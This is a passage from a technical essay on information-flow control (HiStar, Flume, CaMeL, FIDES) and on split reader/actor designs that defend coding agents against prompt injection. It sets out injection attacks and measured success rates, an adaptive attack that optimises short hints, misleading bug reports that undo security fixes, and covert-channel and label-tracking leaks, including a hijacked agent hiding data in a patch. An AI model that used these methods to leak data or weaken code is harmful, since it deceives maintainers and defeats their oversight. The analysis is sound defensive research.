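The scanner can therefore read the files but can't change or export them, and wrap passes its result to the terminal. In the 2006 version, wrap also gives the scanner a private directory for temporary files and kills it after a time limit. An attacker who controls the updates can replace ClamAV with their own program, but wrap starts that program under the same restrictions.

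The kernel is designed to guarantee that if a category forbids data in object A from reaching object B, A can affect B only if a thread that owns that category takes part, either directly or by authorising the flow in advance. This applies to every category that forbids the flow, and to routes through any number of other objects. To find out whether ClamAV can leak the files, a reviewer therefore has to read wrap and trust the kernel, but doesn't have to read ClamAV.

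The guarantee covers only the privacy of the files, so a hijacked scanner can still report that an infected file is clean.

Zeldovich and colleagues applied the same pattern to a web server. Its applications have more than 680,000 lines of code, and its encryption code has 340,000. A 300-line program checks who the user is and starts the application under that user's secrecy category. An attacker who takes over the application can damage that user's data or send nonsense to that user's browser, but can't send the data to anyone else.

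### How restrictions build up

A HiStar thread must add a secrecy category to its own label before it can read data in that category. After that, everything the thread writes must carry the category too, and only a thread that owns the category can remove it from its label. A long-running program that reads ten users' files would collect ten secrecy categories and could then no longer write to any of those users' terminals. This is label creep again, with processes and files instead of variables.

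HiStar gives each thread a clearance, which is an upper limit on its label. The program that downloads virus definitions has too low a clearance to add *uᵣ* to its label, so it can't read the private files. Clearance prevents label creep by blocking the read, so it helps only when the program doesn't need the data. It also keeps secrets away from programs that might leak them indirectly.

For programs that do need the data, HiStar has gates. A gate is a fixed entry point into another program, and a thread that enters through it can gain some of that program's privileges. Suppose a caller wants to look up a name in a phone book service without letting the service keep a record of the query:

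1. The caller creates a secrecy category *xᵣ* and a return gate that carries ownership of *xᵣ*.
2. It adds *xᵣ* to its label and enters the service through the service's gate.
3. Its thread can now read the service's memory but can't change it, so it continues in a private copy labelled *xᵣ*.
4. It finds the number and leaves through the return gate, where it regains ownership and removes *xᵣ*.

The original service never receives the restriction, so it can serve any number of callers without collecting their categories. HiStar's login uses gates in a similar way. If a user mistakenly gives her password to a malicious login service, the service can leak only one bit about it, whether the password was accepted.

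Strict labels also hide information that ordinary programs rely on. The end of a process is itself information, so a restricted process can't signal to the shell that it has finished. HiStar's Unix library offers optional gates that reveal process exits, changes in storage limits, and file creation. File creation reveals the most, because a file name can contain a message.

### What ran, how fast, and what leaked

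HiStar imitates Unix with a library that has no special privileges, so a bug in the library affects only the programs that trigger it. The trusted kernel has about 20,000 lines of code, including device drivers. Most GNU software, including gcc and bash, runs without source changes, while OpenSSH needed small changes to its login code. Some Unix features are missing. For example, HiStar doesn't record when a file was last read, because a restricted program could use those times to leak information.

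Zeldovich and colleagues compared the 2006 version with Linux on identical machines:

| Task | HiStar | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Build the HiStar kernel | 6.2 s | 4.7 s |
| Scan a 100 MB file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s |
| The same scan inside wrap | 18.7 s | not applicable |
| Download a 100 MB file | 9.1 s | 9.0 s |
| Start a trivial program and wait for it to end | 1.35 ms | 0.18 ms |

Isolating the scanner did not measurably slow it down. Starting a program the usual Unix way took 7.5 times as long on HiStar as on Linux, because it required 317 requests to the kernel instead of 9. A more direct method took 0.47 ms. Builds and test suites start many short programs, so this delay would matter more to a coding agent than to a virus scanner. Even so, the build took only about a third longer than on Linux.

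Covert channels are the most serious gap in HiStar's security. A covert channel carries information through something not meant for communication. A restricted program can keep the processor busy for a moment to signal a 1 and stay idle to signal a 0, while an unrestricted program measures how much it slows down. Network services make this easier, because outsiders can time their replies. Zeldovich and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to solve this problem. The time limit in wrap reduces how much a scanner can leak but doesn't close the channel.

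Releasing data safely is also hard. Because wrap controls only where the result goes, Zeldovich and colleagues warn against using it to publish even one bit, such as whether any of the user's files are infected. A hijacked scanner could use that bit to leak any yes-or-no fact about the files.

### Asbestos and Flume

HiStar took its main ideas from Asbestos, an earlier research system. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues describe in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* how one process can act for many users in separate, lightweight contexts, so that the users' data doesn't mix. But Asbestos raised a process's label automatically when a message arrived, which created a fast covert channel.

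Krohn and Tromer explain the attack in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*. A restricted sender can pass a secret to an unrestricted receiver if the receiver starts one helper process for each bit. If a bit is 0, the sender messages that bit's helper, which raises the helper's label and stops it from writing to the receiver. If the bit is 1, the sender does nothing, and after a fixed wait the helper sends the receiver a 1. The receiver records a 0 for each helper that sends nothing, so it gets the whole secret without its own label changing. On Asbestos this could leak kilobits per second, enough to copy a typical access key in less than a second.

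HiStar and Flume both require a process to request any label change before it receives the data. A helper can accept the restriction, in which case it can't write to the receiver whatever the sender does, or decline it and receive nothing from the sender. Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. The proof doesn't cover the processor, memory or disk, or show that Flume's code matches the model.

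Flume brought similar labels to ordinary Linux. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes how it puts the checks in a monitor that carries out most system calls for restricted processes. This keeps Linux's hardware support and regular improvements, but the trusted code includes all of Linux as well as about 21,500 lines of Flume.

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a 91,000-line wiki program that checked permission to read a page in 41 separate places, so one forgotten check could expose private pages. They changed about 1,000 lines and added a launcher of about the same size, which starts the wiki code with the right labels and passes its pages to the user's browser. Two known flaws remained in the wiki code but could no longer reveal private data. They also found a leak that nobody had documented. A user named Bob could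 try to create a page called ReasonsToFireBob and learn that a secret page with that name already existed.

The Flume version served 43% fewer page views and 34% fewer edits per second. Hit counters, indexing and support for multiple languages stopped working because they passed data between users through shared files. Krohn and colleagues could have restored these features by writing a special program to release the data for each one, but ran out of time.

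### Why mainstream systems did not follow

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the 2011 article, describes an earlier attempt to enforce information-flow control. In the 1980s, the US government announced that it would require this of computers handling several levels of classified data, and several vendors built such systems. They were slow, clumsy and years behind their competitors in features, and the government often waived the requirement before dropping it. The commentary presents HiStar as convincing for tasks in which untrusted code reads sensitive data, but notes that nobody had tried it for general-purpose computing, where the 1980s systems had failed.

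In *Perspectives on Security*, Lampson (2015) names HiStar as an example of decentralised flow control in languages and operating systems, and writes that "so far, none of this has been practical." His broader explanation is that people rarely buy security because it is expensive to configure and stops them from doing things, and that they want detailed policies but can manage only coarse ones.

Lampson's slides give no measurements, and the results from HiStar and Flume rule out some simpler explanations. Speed can't be the whole reason, since scanning for viruses took no extra time and a build took only a third longer. Incompatibility can't be either, because gcc and bash ran unchanged. A new operating system lacks Linux's drivers and steady maintenance, but Flume avoided that problem.

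The features that broke in MoinMoin fit Lampson's explanation better. A hit counter is harmless to most people, but it reveals to one user something about what the others have read. Under strict labels, somebody has to decide whether to allow that flow and, if so, write code for it. Ordinary software contains many such small flows, and its users notice a missing feature much sooner than they notice that a leak was prevented.

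Linux has mandatory labels in SELinux, but an administrator sets the policy centrally, and programs can't create their own categories the way wrap does for a single scan. Virtual machines, which Lampson lists among the successes, require even less, because they separate whole systems and leave the programs inside free to share data as before.

### Following data through a build

A coding agent runs untrusted code next to sensitive data, a problem that HiStar handled well. The software that runs the agent's loop could track labels without help from the kernel, but it has access only to each command and its output, with no record of which files the command read.

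Suppose the maintainer lets the agent test the parser on the private configuration file that a company sent him. His monitor creates a secrecy category *cᵣ* for the file and keeps the ownership. On a system like HiStar, the kernel could follow the data through these steps:

1. The agent runs a test that loads the company's file. The test process must add *cᵣ* to its label first.
2. The test saves the parsed settings in a cache file, which must carry *cᵣ* too.
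3. A later command compiles the cache into a test program. The compiler takes on *cᵣ*, and so does the program it writes.
4. The agent runs the program and asks for its output. Whatever process collects the output needs *cᵣ* and can then no longer open a pull request.

In the last step, a tracker in the agent's loop would detect only a command that runs some program from the build directory. It would miss the connection to the company unless it treated every command as if it may have read every file. The kernel needs neither this assumption nor any help from the compiler.

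Integrity categories would track the stranger's influence in the same way. The maintainer gives his main branch and his release script the category *m_w*, and the stranger's report has no categories. An agent that reads the report must run without *m_w*, so the files it builds also lack it. The release script can't read those files, so a compiled file left behind by a hostile test can't get into a release unless an owner of *m_w* endorses it.

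The release script's compiler and libraries then need *m_w* too, or the script couldn't read them. The HiStar web server had the same problem, so its applications owned the user's integrity category instead of having it in their labels. With the category in their labels, they could not have read their own libraries.

Secrecy labels would break many builds. A process with *cᵣ* may not create a file in an unlabelled directory, because everyone who can read the directory would see the file's name. Many builds write their output next to the source code, so the test would fail with a permission error. The monitor would have to prepare a private build directory first, as wrap does for the scanner's temporary files.

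The kernel also can't track data through the model. Most models run on their developers' computers, so the context has to cross the network, and a process with *cᵣ* can't send it. A small program that owns *cᵣ* could send it if the company accepts that the model's developer will see its file. That program would have to put every category from the request on the model's reply, because the maintainer's kernel can't track what happens on another computer.

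Running the model locally would not give finer labels, because the kernel treats the model as one process. *Laminar*, a system that labels both files and the data inside programs, is based on the observation that operating systems track data within a program inefficiently. Label creep in the model's context therefore needs other remedies.

### What a releasing program has to judge

The wrap program could be so small because it passes a short result to somebody who is already allowed to read the files, and it doesn't need to interpret that result. An agent's releasing program sends data to people who aren't allowed to see the original, so it has to check what the data might reveal.

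If the output is narrow enough, the maintainer can work out in advance the most it could leak. Suppose the tests read the company's file in a restricted process, and a releasing program tells the agent only whether they passed. Each run then reveals at most one bit, apart from covert channels. The monitor described earlier allows 30 runs per session, so a hijacked agent could learn up to 30 bits about the file. That is almost enough to reveal one of the company's IPv4 network addresses, which have 32 bits. The maintainer could allow only ten runs, or use an invented file for most runs.

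A patch has no comparable limit. An agent that knew the address could hide it in 32 arbitrary choices, such as which of two equivalent statements comes first, and a program that searched the patch for text from the company's file would find nothing. As with the registry secret, it is safer to keep the file out of the session that writes the patch.

Counting bits doesn't help with integrity, because changing a single character can turn a correct check into a faulty one. The kernel can ensure that a patch reaches the main branch only through a program that owns *m_w*. That program can be short only if it leaves endorsing each patch to the maintainer, as under Jif's rules.

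The explanation that comes with the patch can mislead the maintainer. It is free text from a model that has read the stranger's report, and it might describe a weakened check as a deliberate simplification. A releasing program could instead fill in a fixed form with the issue number, the changed files and the test results. The monitor can establish all of these itself, so the program would stay small. However, the maintainer would have to work out from the code alone why the patch is supposed to fix the crash.

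## Agents split into a reader and an actor: three experiments

An operating system treats a model and its whole context as one process, so it can't keep the stranger's report apart from the maintainer's request once both are in that context. Keeping them apart requires two contexts, so a split agent has a reader model, which reads untrusted text, and an acting model, which can call consequential tools. The two may be copies of the same model. Software between them controls what the reader can send to the acting model, and researchers have tested three quite different rules for this.

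The basic design comes from a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, in which Willison (2023) proposed that an ordinary program, the controller, should carry everything between the two models. If the user requests a summary of an email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The acting model requests a summary of VAR1, and the controller has the reader write one and stores it as VAR2. The acting model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. The acting model receives only the names, which are called opaque variables. Willison allowed one exception, an answer from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check it. He called his solution "pretty bad", partly because a single mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. The reader can also put a false value into a variable, a flaw that Willison (2025),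 in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the designers of CaMeL, a later system, with identifying. If the reader extracts Bob's email address from some notes, an injection in the notes can replace it with the attacker's address, and the acting model then sends Bob's document there.

### Numbers and fixed choices instead of text

An acting model can forward a summary without reading it, but it can't fix a bug that it knows nothing about. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore widened Willison's exception. Their reader may send data to the acting model if the data belongs to one of four types:

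| Type | Example for a bug report | Why it can't contain an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | The line with the bug | An instruction needs words |
| Floating-point number | Seconds until the crash | The same |
| Boolean | Whether the crash happens every time | It has only two values |
| Choice from a fixed list | "Crash" or "wrong result" | The developer has vetted every option |

The reader may not send free text to the actor, which has the tools, because a summary can repeat the injection or a new version of it. A developer can combine several fields into one message, called a handoff, but must keep lists short and should limit the size of numbers, because a long list of numbers or a single integer with several hundred digits could spell out text letter by letter. The actor may send the reader any data, because the reader has no way to act on it.

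Their software-repair agent works in three steps:

1. The reader gets the bug report and a read-only copy of the repository. It searches the code for the fault and returns the file's position in a sorted list of all files, plus the line numbers.
2. A small Python program checks the format of this handoff and adds trusted settings, such as the test command and the maximum size of a patch.
3. The acting model opens the file, makes a small edit near those lines, runs the tests and submits a patch. It never receives the bug report.

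The reader may also write down its evidence, but only for a human auditor.

The team tested this agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues with tests that decide whether a patch works. Removing the feature requests left 247 bugs. The attack was a short text at the end of each report that told the agent to create an unrelated file. The team also built a shopping agent that reads product reviews and a scheduling agent that reads other people's emails:

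| Task and model | Useful work, undefended | Useful work, split | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The split did not reduce performance in the two tasks where a few values are enough to make the decision. The shopping reader reduces each review to two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. An injection in a review could make the reader return a support score of zero, but the reviewer could get the same score by writing a scathing review. The output therefore passes Bernstein's test, because an attacker who dictates it gains nothing new. The scheduling reader returns time slots from a fixed list and stores the meeting description as an opaque variable.

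A bug report is harder to reduce to numbers. File and line numbers tell the acting model where to look, but not what goes wrong there or what should happen instead. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop from 49.7% to 14.6% to this missing context. In their May 2026 revision, they report a smaller drop with GPT-5.2, from 68.3% to 45.0%. The split agent kept 66% of the undefended agent's successes, up from 29%. The revision also describes more kinds of code region relevant to a fix, such as possible callers of the buggy code, so the acting model probably had more information. The model also changed, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the handoff.

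Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead an agent with false information, because such attacks leave its task unchanged, so a hijacked reader can still point the acting model to the wrong file. The guarantee also covers only the handoff from the reader to the acting model. It doesn't cover text written by strangers in the files that the acting model opens.

### The OpenClaw pipeline and its 649 attacks

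Typed handoffs need a new design for each task, so a developer may prefer to let the reader write an ordinary summary. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tests this with an email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The reader's only tool stores a summary. The actor can fetch the summary and send email, but it never receives the original message. The full version of the pipeline stores the summary as JSON, with named fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. The summary of the body is still free text.

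The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge from Microsoft in which participants wrote emails that tricked an assistant into sending unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different emails that had succeeded in the challenge and tried them on a single agent, running GPT-5 mini, that both read and sent mail. Only 649 still worked. They then ran those 649 against three other designs:

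| Design | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent that writes a JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 | 0% |

The reported 323-fold improvement from isolation is 100% divided by 0.31%. The 100% was guaranteed because Cheng and Tsao's pool contains only emails that had just succeeded against the single agent. That agent samples its words at random, so it would probably have resisted some of them in a second run. The comparison between 92 successes and 2 is more informative because both designs faced the same pool, and the gap is far too large to be chance. The gap between 2 and 0 could easily be chance, since even if JSON made no difference, both successes would fall in the version without it a quarter of the time.

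Another of their numbers seems to contradict the zero. In the full pipeline, injected content leaked into 63.7% of the summaries, or about 413 of 649. The pipeline includes a program that searches summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but in the experiment it only recorded what it found and let every summary through. (If the leak rate counts that program's matches, it would miss reworded injections and might include harmless addresses.)

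The two results are compatible because they count different events. A leak means that injected content reached the acting model, while a success means that the acting model sent the attacker's email. In roughly 413 runs, some injected content reached the acting model, but the model didn't act on it. Separating the tools guaranteed only that the reader couldn't send anything itself. The acting model could still have followed injected instructions in a summary, and the protection against that came from the rewording and the model's own resistance, both of which can fail.

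Cheng and Tsao write that the defence holds however convincing an injection is. That is true only of the reader's lack of tools. Elsewhere they concede that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to place instructions in fields that the actor acts on. The list of action items looks like an easy target because it is meant to pass on requests.

A fixed set of attacks can show that a design fails, rank designs against attacks already in use, and bound the success rate of further attacks of the same kind. If the 649 emails were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But the emails targeted a different assistant, and their writers had no reason to make the attacks work after being summarized. An attacker who knows about the pipeline would write an email whose summary does the harm, and Cheng and Tsao did not test any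 such adaptive attack. They also did not report how well the pipeline handles ordinary email, so we don't know how much it reduces the assistant's usefulness.

### A hint of at most 100 characters

Several of the researchers behind typed handoffs later returned to free text but limited its length. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that injections that still work on the strongest models tend to be long. The facts an acting model needs for its next step are often short.

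In their design, both models receive the same instructions and the same record of commands and results. Only the reader, which they call the Explore Agent, also gets the bug report. Each step of the repair then goes like this:

1. The reader decides which command it would run next. No software executes that command.
2. If the acting model needs a fact from the report to choose the same command, the reader writes a hint. Otherwise it sends nothing.
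3. Software truncates or blocks any hint above the limit, and another model blocks hints that look like injections.
4. The acting model, called the Safe Agent, receives the hint with a warning that it is untrusted, and runs a command of its own choice.

The hint can be short because the reader has the acting model's record and only needs to supply what is missing from it. For the maintainer's bug, the hint might be these 36 characters: "Crash when the config file is empty."

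The limit on each hint is the hint budget. Hu and colleagues tested a budget of 100 characters with GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, with an instruction in each report to delete a file or to write a secret code into one. They compared it with a split agent that allowed no communication at all and with an undefended agent:

| What the acting model receives from the report | Bugs fixed | Injections carried out |
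|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| The whole report | 61.2% | 97.0% |

Allowing 100 characters of hints raised the repair rate from zero to 62.5% and let none of these attacks through. Giving the acting model the whole report did not meaningfully improve the repair rate, which differed by only 1.3 points, or three bugs, but it let nearly every attack succeed. The last row overstates the danger of a wider channel alone, because the undefended agent also lacks the detector and the warning.

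Hu and colleagues also tested budgets from 50 to 200 characters, as well as no limit. Larger budgets raised both the repair rate and the success rate of attacks. They measured repairs on only 20 bugs and repeated the search for an attack 10 times, so a single result changes the repair rate by 5 percentage points or the attack rate by 10. These samples are large enough to show the direction of the trade-off but too small to identify the best budget. At 50 and 100 characters, running the pair cost about twice as much as running the ordinary agent.

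The test on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 200 characters. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. The share of tasks completed rose slightly overall, from 61.9% to 62.9%, but fell from 90.5% to 66.7% for tasks that use the chat program Slack.

### An attack designed for the hint channel

Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works. They had a model write hints of at most 100 characters, try them on the acting model and the detector, and revise them up to 100 times. This produced 20 hints, 10 for each of the two harmful actions. They then added text to each bug report telling the reader to copy one of the hints word for word. When they tested the reader and the acting model separately, the reader always obeyed, and the acting model never carried out the harmful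 action in its next command.

The acting model carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 complete repair sessions (4.7%). A hint passed the detector at least once in 57 of the sessions, and the attack succeeded in about a fifth of those. One hint claimed that a file failed to load because a certain string was missing at its end. The acting model looked for the file and searched the repository for a rule that required the string, much as it would investigate a real report, rather than adding the string at once. Hu and colleagues compared hint budgets by testing only the next command, which misses harm later in a session, so their comparison probably makes every budget look safer than it is.

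When the researchers reran the 11 sessions in which an attack had succeeded, five times each, no attack succeeded in any of the 55 repetitions. They conclude that success was random, and suggest running an agent several times and taking a vote. If attacks had a 4.7% chance of succeeding in each session, all 55 would fail about 7% of the time, so the result is a little surprising but possible. It also means that someone who tested a new defence only on those 11 sessions might credit it with a perfect result that the old one would have achieved too.

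At a rate of 4.7%, an attacker who filed a thousand such reports would succeed about 47 times, even if failures are random. Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee and might be defeated by stronger attacks. A patient attacker could also tailor hints to each repository, which they did not do with their 20 hints.

### How wide the channels are

The three designs are easier to compare by how much information can pass from the reader to the actor. Suppose the maintainer's library has 256 files of up to 1,024 lines each. Naming a file takes 8 bits and naming a line takes up to 10, so a handoff with one location carries at most 18 bits, plus up to 10 for each further line. A 100-character hint written in the 95 printable ASCII characters could carry up to 657 bits.

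| | Jacob and colleagues | Cheng and Tsao | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses | File and line numbers | A summary with free text | A short hint at each step |
| Maximum width | 18 bits for one location | No limit reported | 657 bits per hint |
| What the design enforces | The handoff contains none of the stranger's words | The reader can't send email | The reader can't run commands, and each hint is short |
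| Share of the undefended agent's repairs kept | 29%, later 66% | Not tested on repairs | 102% |

The two repair tests used different selections of bugs, so the last row is only a rough comparison. Still, it suggests that a sentence about the symptom helps the acting model much more than a location alone.

The hint budget limits the length of each hint but not the total for a session. Over 40 steps, a hijacked reader could send 4,000 characters, which is longer than many bug reports. The reader's instructions forbid it to repeat earlier hints, but a hijacked reader may not follow them. A session limit would close this gap, and the program that enforces the existing limit could also enforce this one.

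Only the typed handoff rules out a whole class of attacks however a model behaves. OpenSSH's request table is similar because a compromised child process can fill in only the fields the table provides. The summary and the hint rely on the acting model to treat text as information rather than as an order, so a stronger model or a better detector makes them safer but doesn't guarantee safety.

A stronger result holds if the acting model decides its tool calls before the reader returns anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes the dual-model pattern and notes that an injection can't add a tool call because the reader has no tools and only answers queries. This result doesn't apply to bug fixing, where the acting model chooses its commands after receiving a location or a hint, and even a bare line number can change what it does next.

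### When the hint steers the patch

The attacks in both repair experiments tried to make the agent delete a file, create a file or put a secret code in a file, all of which had nothing to do with the reported bug. Anyone who reads the patch would notice such a change. The maintainer has more reason to fear a patch that looks like a repair but weakens a check, and none of the three experiments measured that.

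Results from undefended agents suggest that misleading bug reports are a serious risk. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which 46 of 51 misleading reports led a repair agent to a harmful outcome. In 13 of those cases the harm was only wasted effort, but 13 of the 14 reports meant to undo an earlier security fix succeeded. Attackers don't need to write such reports by hand. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a model rewrote real issues, keeping the original repair goal and adding requirements that would make the code vulnerable.

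A narrow channel might stop a long list of false requirements, but one false claim fits easily. A hijacked reader could send this hint:

"The crash comes from the length check in parse(). Files load fine without it."

The hint has 77 characters and contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for orders would have little reason to flag it. Its claim also concerns the bug that the acting model is trying to fix. The acting model may look for evidence, as it often did with the optimised hints. If removing the check stops the crash and no test covers the check's purpose, the evidence will seem to support the hint.

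With a typed handoff, the attacker can name the line with the length check but can't claim that the check is wrong, so the acting model would have to come up with the harmful edit itself. That makes the attack much harder but not impossible. The attacker could test lines that contain checks on a private copy, looking for one where the model tends to "repair" the code by weakening the check. He could then write a report that leads the reading model to that line.

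So a narrow channel isn't enough to make the patch trustworthy. How much it helps depends on who decides what correct behaviour is. The maintainer already wants his parser to handle an empty file without crashing, so a report of that crash only has to help the model find the fault. He can require the patch to pass the library's existing tests and a new test that failed before the patch. But if a stranger reports that the parser rejects valid files, the stranger is defining which files are valid. A test based on that definition would pass after a harmful change, even if the report were limited to 77 characters rather than 4,000.

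The maintainer could begin each repair with a typed handoff and allow hints only if that fails. If GPT-5.2's results carried over to his library, the typed handoff alone would fix nearly half of the bugs. For those patches, he would know that the stranger had chosen only a location, provided the files contained none of the stranger's text. When a repair needs a hint, the monitor can show him the exact wording the acting model received, and he can check the hint's claims against the code before he reads the patch.

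## CaMeL, FIDES and GIF: labelling values, contexts or tokens

A split agent limits what the reader can pass to the acting model, but it doesn't track how the acting model uses a hint. Labels can't track this precisely either when every output must take the combined label of the whole context.

Suppose the maintainer runs an ordinary agent with a single context, and lets it push only while that context is trusted:

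| Newest text in the context | Label of the context | May the agent push? |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | public, trusted | Yes |
| The parser's code | public, trusted | Yes |
| Issue 412 | public, untrusted | No |
| The corrected parser | public, untrusted | No |
| A request to fix a typo in the manual | public, untrusted | No |

Reading the issue once blocks every later push in the session, because the issue stays in the context. Even the typo fix, which has nothing to do with the stranger, has to wait for a new session. HiStar's long-running processes had the same problem, called label creep. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls it taint explosion.

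Coarse labels protect as well as fine ones but forbid more actions, so researchers have tried using finer labels. CaMeL labels each value in a program, FIDES labels the context but keeps untrusted text out of it, and GIF estimates the flow between individual tokens. Coarser isolation had a different effect in Chrome, where isolating sites instead of origins protected less but broke fewer pages.

### Writing the program before reading the issue

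Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's pair of models, but the acting model no longer chooses its tool calls one at a time. It translates the user's request into a program, and an interpreter runs the program. The reader interprets untrusted tool results for the program but can't change it, as Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA*, a paper on a related system. For issue 412, the program might be:

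```
issue = read_issue(412)
name  = ask_reader("Which file has the bug?", issue)
code  = read_file(name)
patch = ask_reader("Write a patch for this bug.", issue, code)
push_branch("fix-412", patch)
```

Each value carries *capabilities*, which record where the data came from and who may receive it. The interpreter derives a new value's capabilities from those of its inputs, and before each tool call it checks the arguments' capabilities against the tool's policy. The maintainer's policy for pushing could require the branch name to come from his own request but accept a patch that anyone has influenced. The stranger has influenced `issue`, `name`, `code` and `patch` (`code` because he helped to choose the file), but not the branch name "fix-412", so the interpreter allows the push.

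An instruction hidden in the issue can't add a push to the main branch, because the acting model wrote the program before any model read the issue. Each value also has its own label. If the program loads the company's private configuration file into another variable, only values computed from that variable become private, and the push, which uses none of them, still goes through. If the whole context had a single label, loading the private file would have blocked the push.

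None of this makes the patch more trustworthy. CaMeL establishes that the stranger may have influenced it, which the maintainer knew already.

A plan fixed in advance also has to anticipate the format of what the tools return. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's program must parse the result before any model has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of several CaMeL agents working together, found that the standard tool descriptions in its two benchmarks didn't specify result formats. The researchers added them to every description, which the paper calls a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for an issue tracker, whose records all have the same fields. It is less convincing for a shell, where each command formats its output differently and a crash can print almost anything.

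A coding agent also normally looks at a failed test before deciding which file to open next. CaMeL's program could contain a loop that passes each failure to the reader and asks it for another patch. But the acting model would then have to predict how the repair would go, and the reader would make nearly every decision about the code.

Somebody also has to write CaMeL's policies. Girrens and Wang note that these policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that CaMeL's security then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL has no language for rules about a whole run. The maintainer's rule that the agent may push once, after a test run has passed, is a rule of this kind, so he would still want the monitor that enforces it.

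### Two leaks around the interpreter

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways in which data can escape CaMeL's tracking. The first is a classic problem for any system that checks labels only while a program runs. This fragment shows it with the secret number from the Jif example:

```
first = True
found = True
if secret == 7:
    first = False
if first:
    found = False
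if found:
    send("The secret is 7")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. If the secret is 7, the program changes `first`, which becomes secret. It then skips the line that would have changed `found`, so `found` stays true and public, and the interpreter allows the message to be sent. If the secret is any other number, `found` becomes false and the program sends nothing. Jif's compiler, which checks both paths in advance, would reject the fragment.

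The second leak is in the retry loop, ordinary Python code around the interpreter that starts another run when one fails. Whether a policy stops a run can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit. Most flow-control systems tolerate a one-bit leak, but nothing tracks this loop, so repeated runs can reveal the whole secret.

Both leaks need a program of a particular shape. The model that writes CaMeL's programs has read only the user's request, so an outside attacker would have trouble getting it to write one. I would treat the leaks more as evidence about CaMeL's guarantee than as practical attacks. CaMeL has no theorem establishing which flows its tracking catches, and it misses these two.

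Garby and colleagues built a language that closes both gaps. Every value carries a label, and every conversation with a model carries the combined labels of all the messages sent in it. A program can copy a conversation, ask an untrusted question in the copy and then discard the copy, leaving the original's label unchanged. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code. The proof has been checked by computer, but it does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

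An agent written in this language completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its label checks on as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. CaMeL completed half as many with its checks on. Two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. The theorem doesn't rule out such attacks, because a program's own policy may permit a harmful flow.

### Leaving the issue unread

FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the results of earlier ones. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the context a single label and compare every tool result with it. If adding a result would make the context's label more restrictive, the software stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. Willison's controller hid all untrusted results, but FIDES can hide individual fields.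 After fetching issue 412, the model might receive this:

| Field | Label | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Issue number | trusted | 412 |
| Status | trusted | open |
| Title | untrusted | #read_issue_0.title |
| Description | untrusted | #read_issue_0.body |

The context is still trusted, so the agent may push. It may also forward the description to a colleague without reading it, if the policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message.

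To fix the bug, the model needs information from the description. It can ask an isolated model a restricted question, which amounts to a small endorsement, or it can call the `inspect` tool, which copies the description into the context. The context then becomes untrusted, and the software refuses every push. FIDES therefore postpones label creep until the model needs the data, so the maintainer can have the agent finish all its other work first. But once the agent has read the description this way, it can't carry out a push it planned beforehand, as CaMeL's program can.

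FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. For a fixed sequence of tool calls, let *g* be its effect on the stored data. If data sets *d₁* and *d₂* differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d₁*) and *g*(*d₂*) differ at most in their secrets. The property doesn't restrict which sequence the agent chooses. An agent that opened a pull request only when the registry secret began with "a" would leak that fact without violating explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because noninterference would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

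They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's four simulated environments with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

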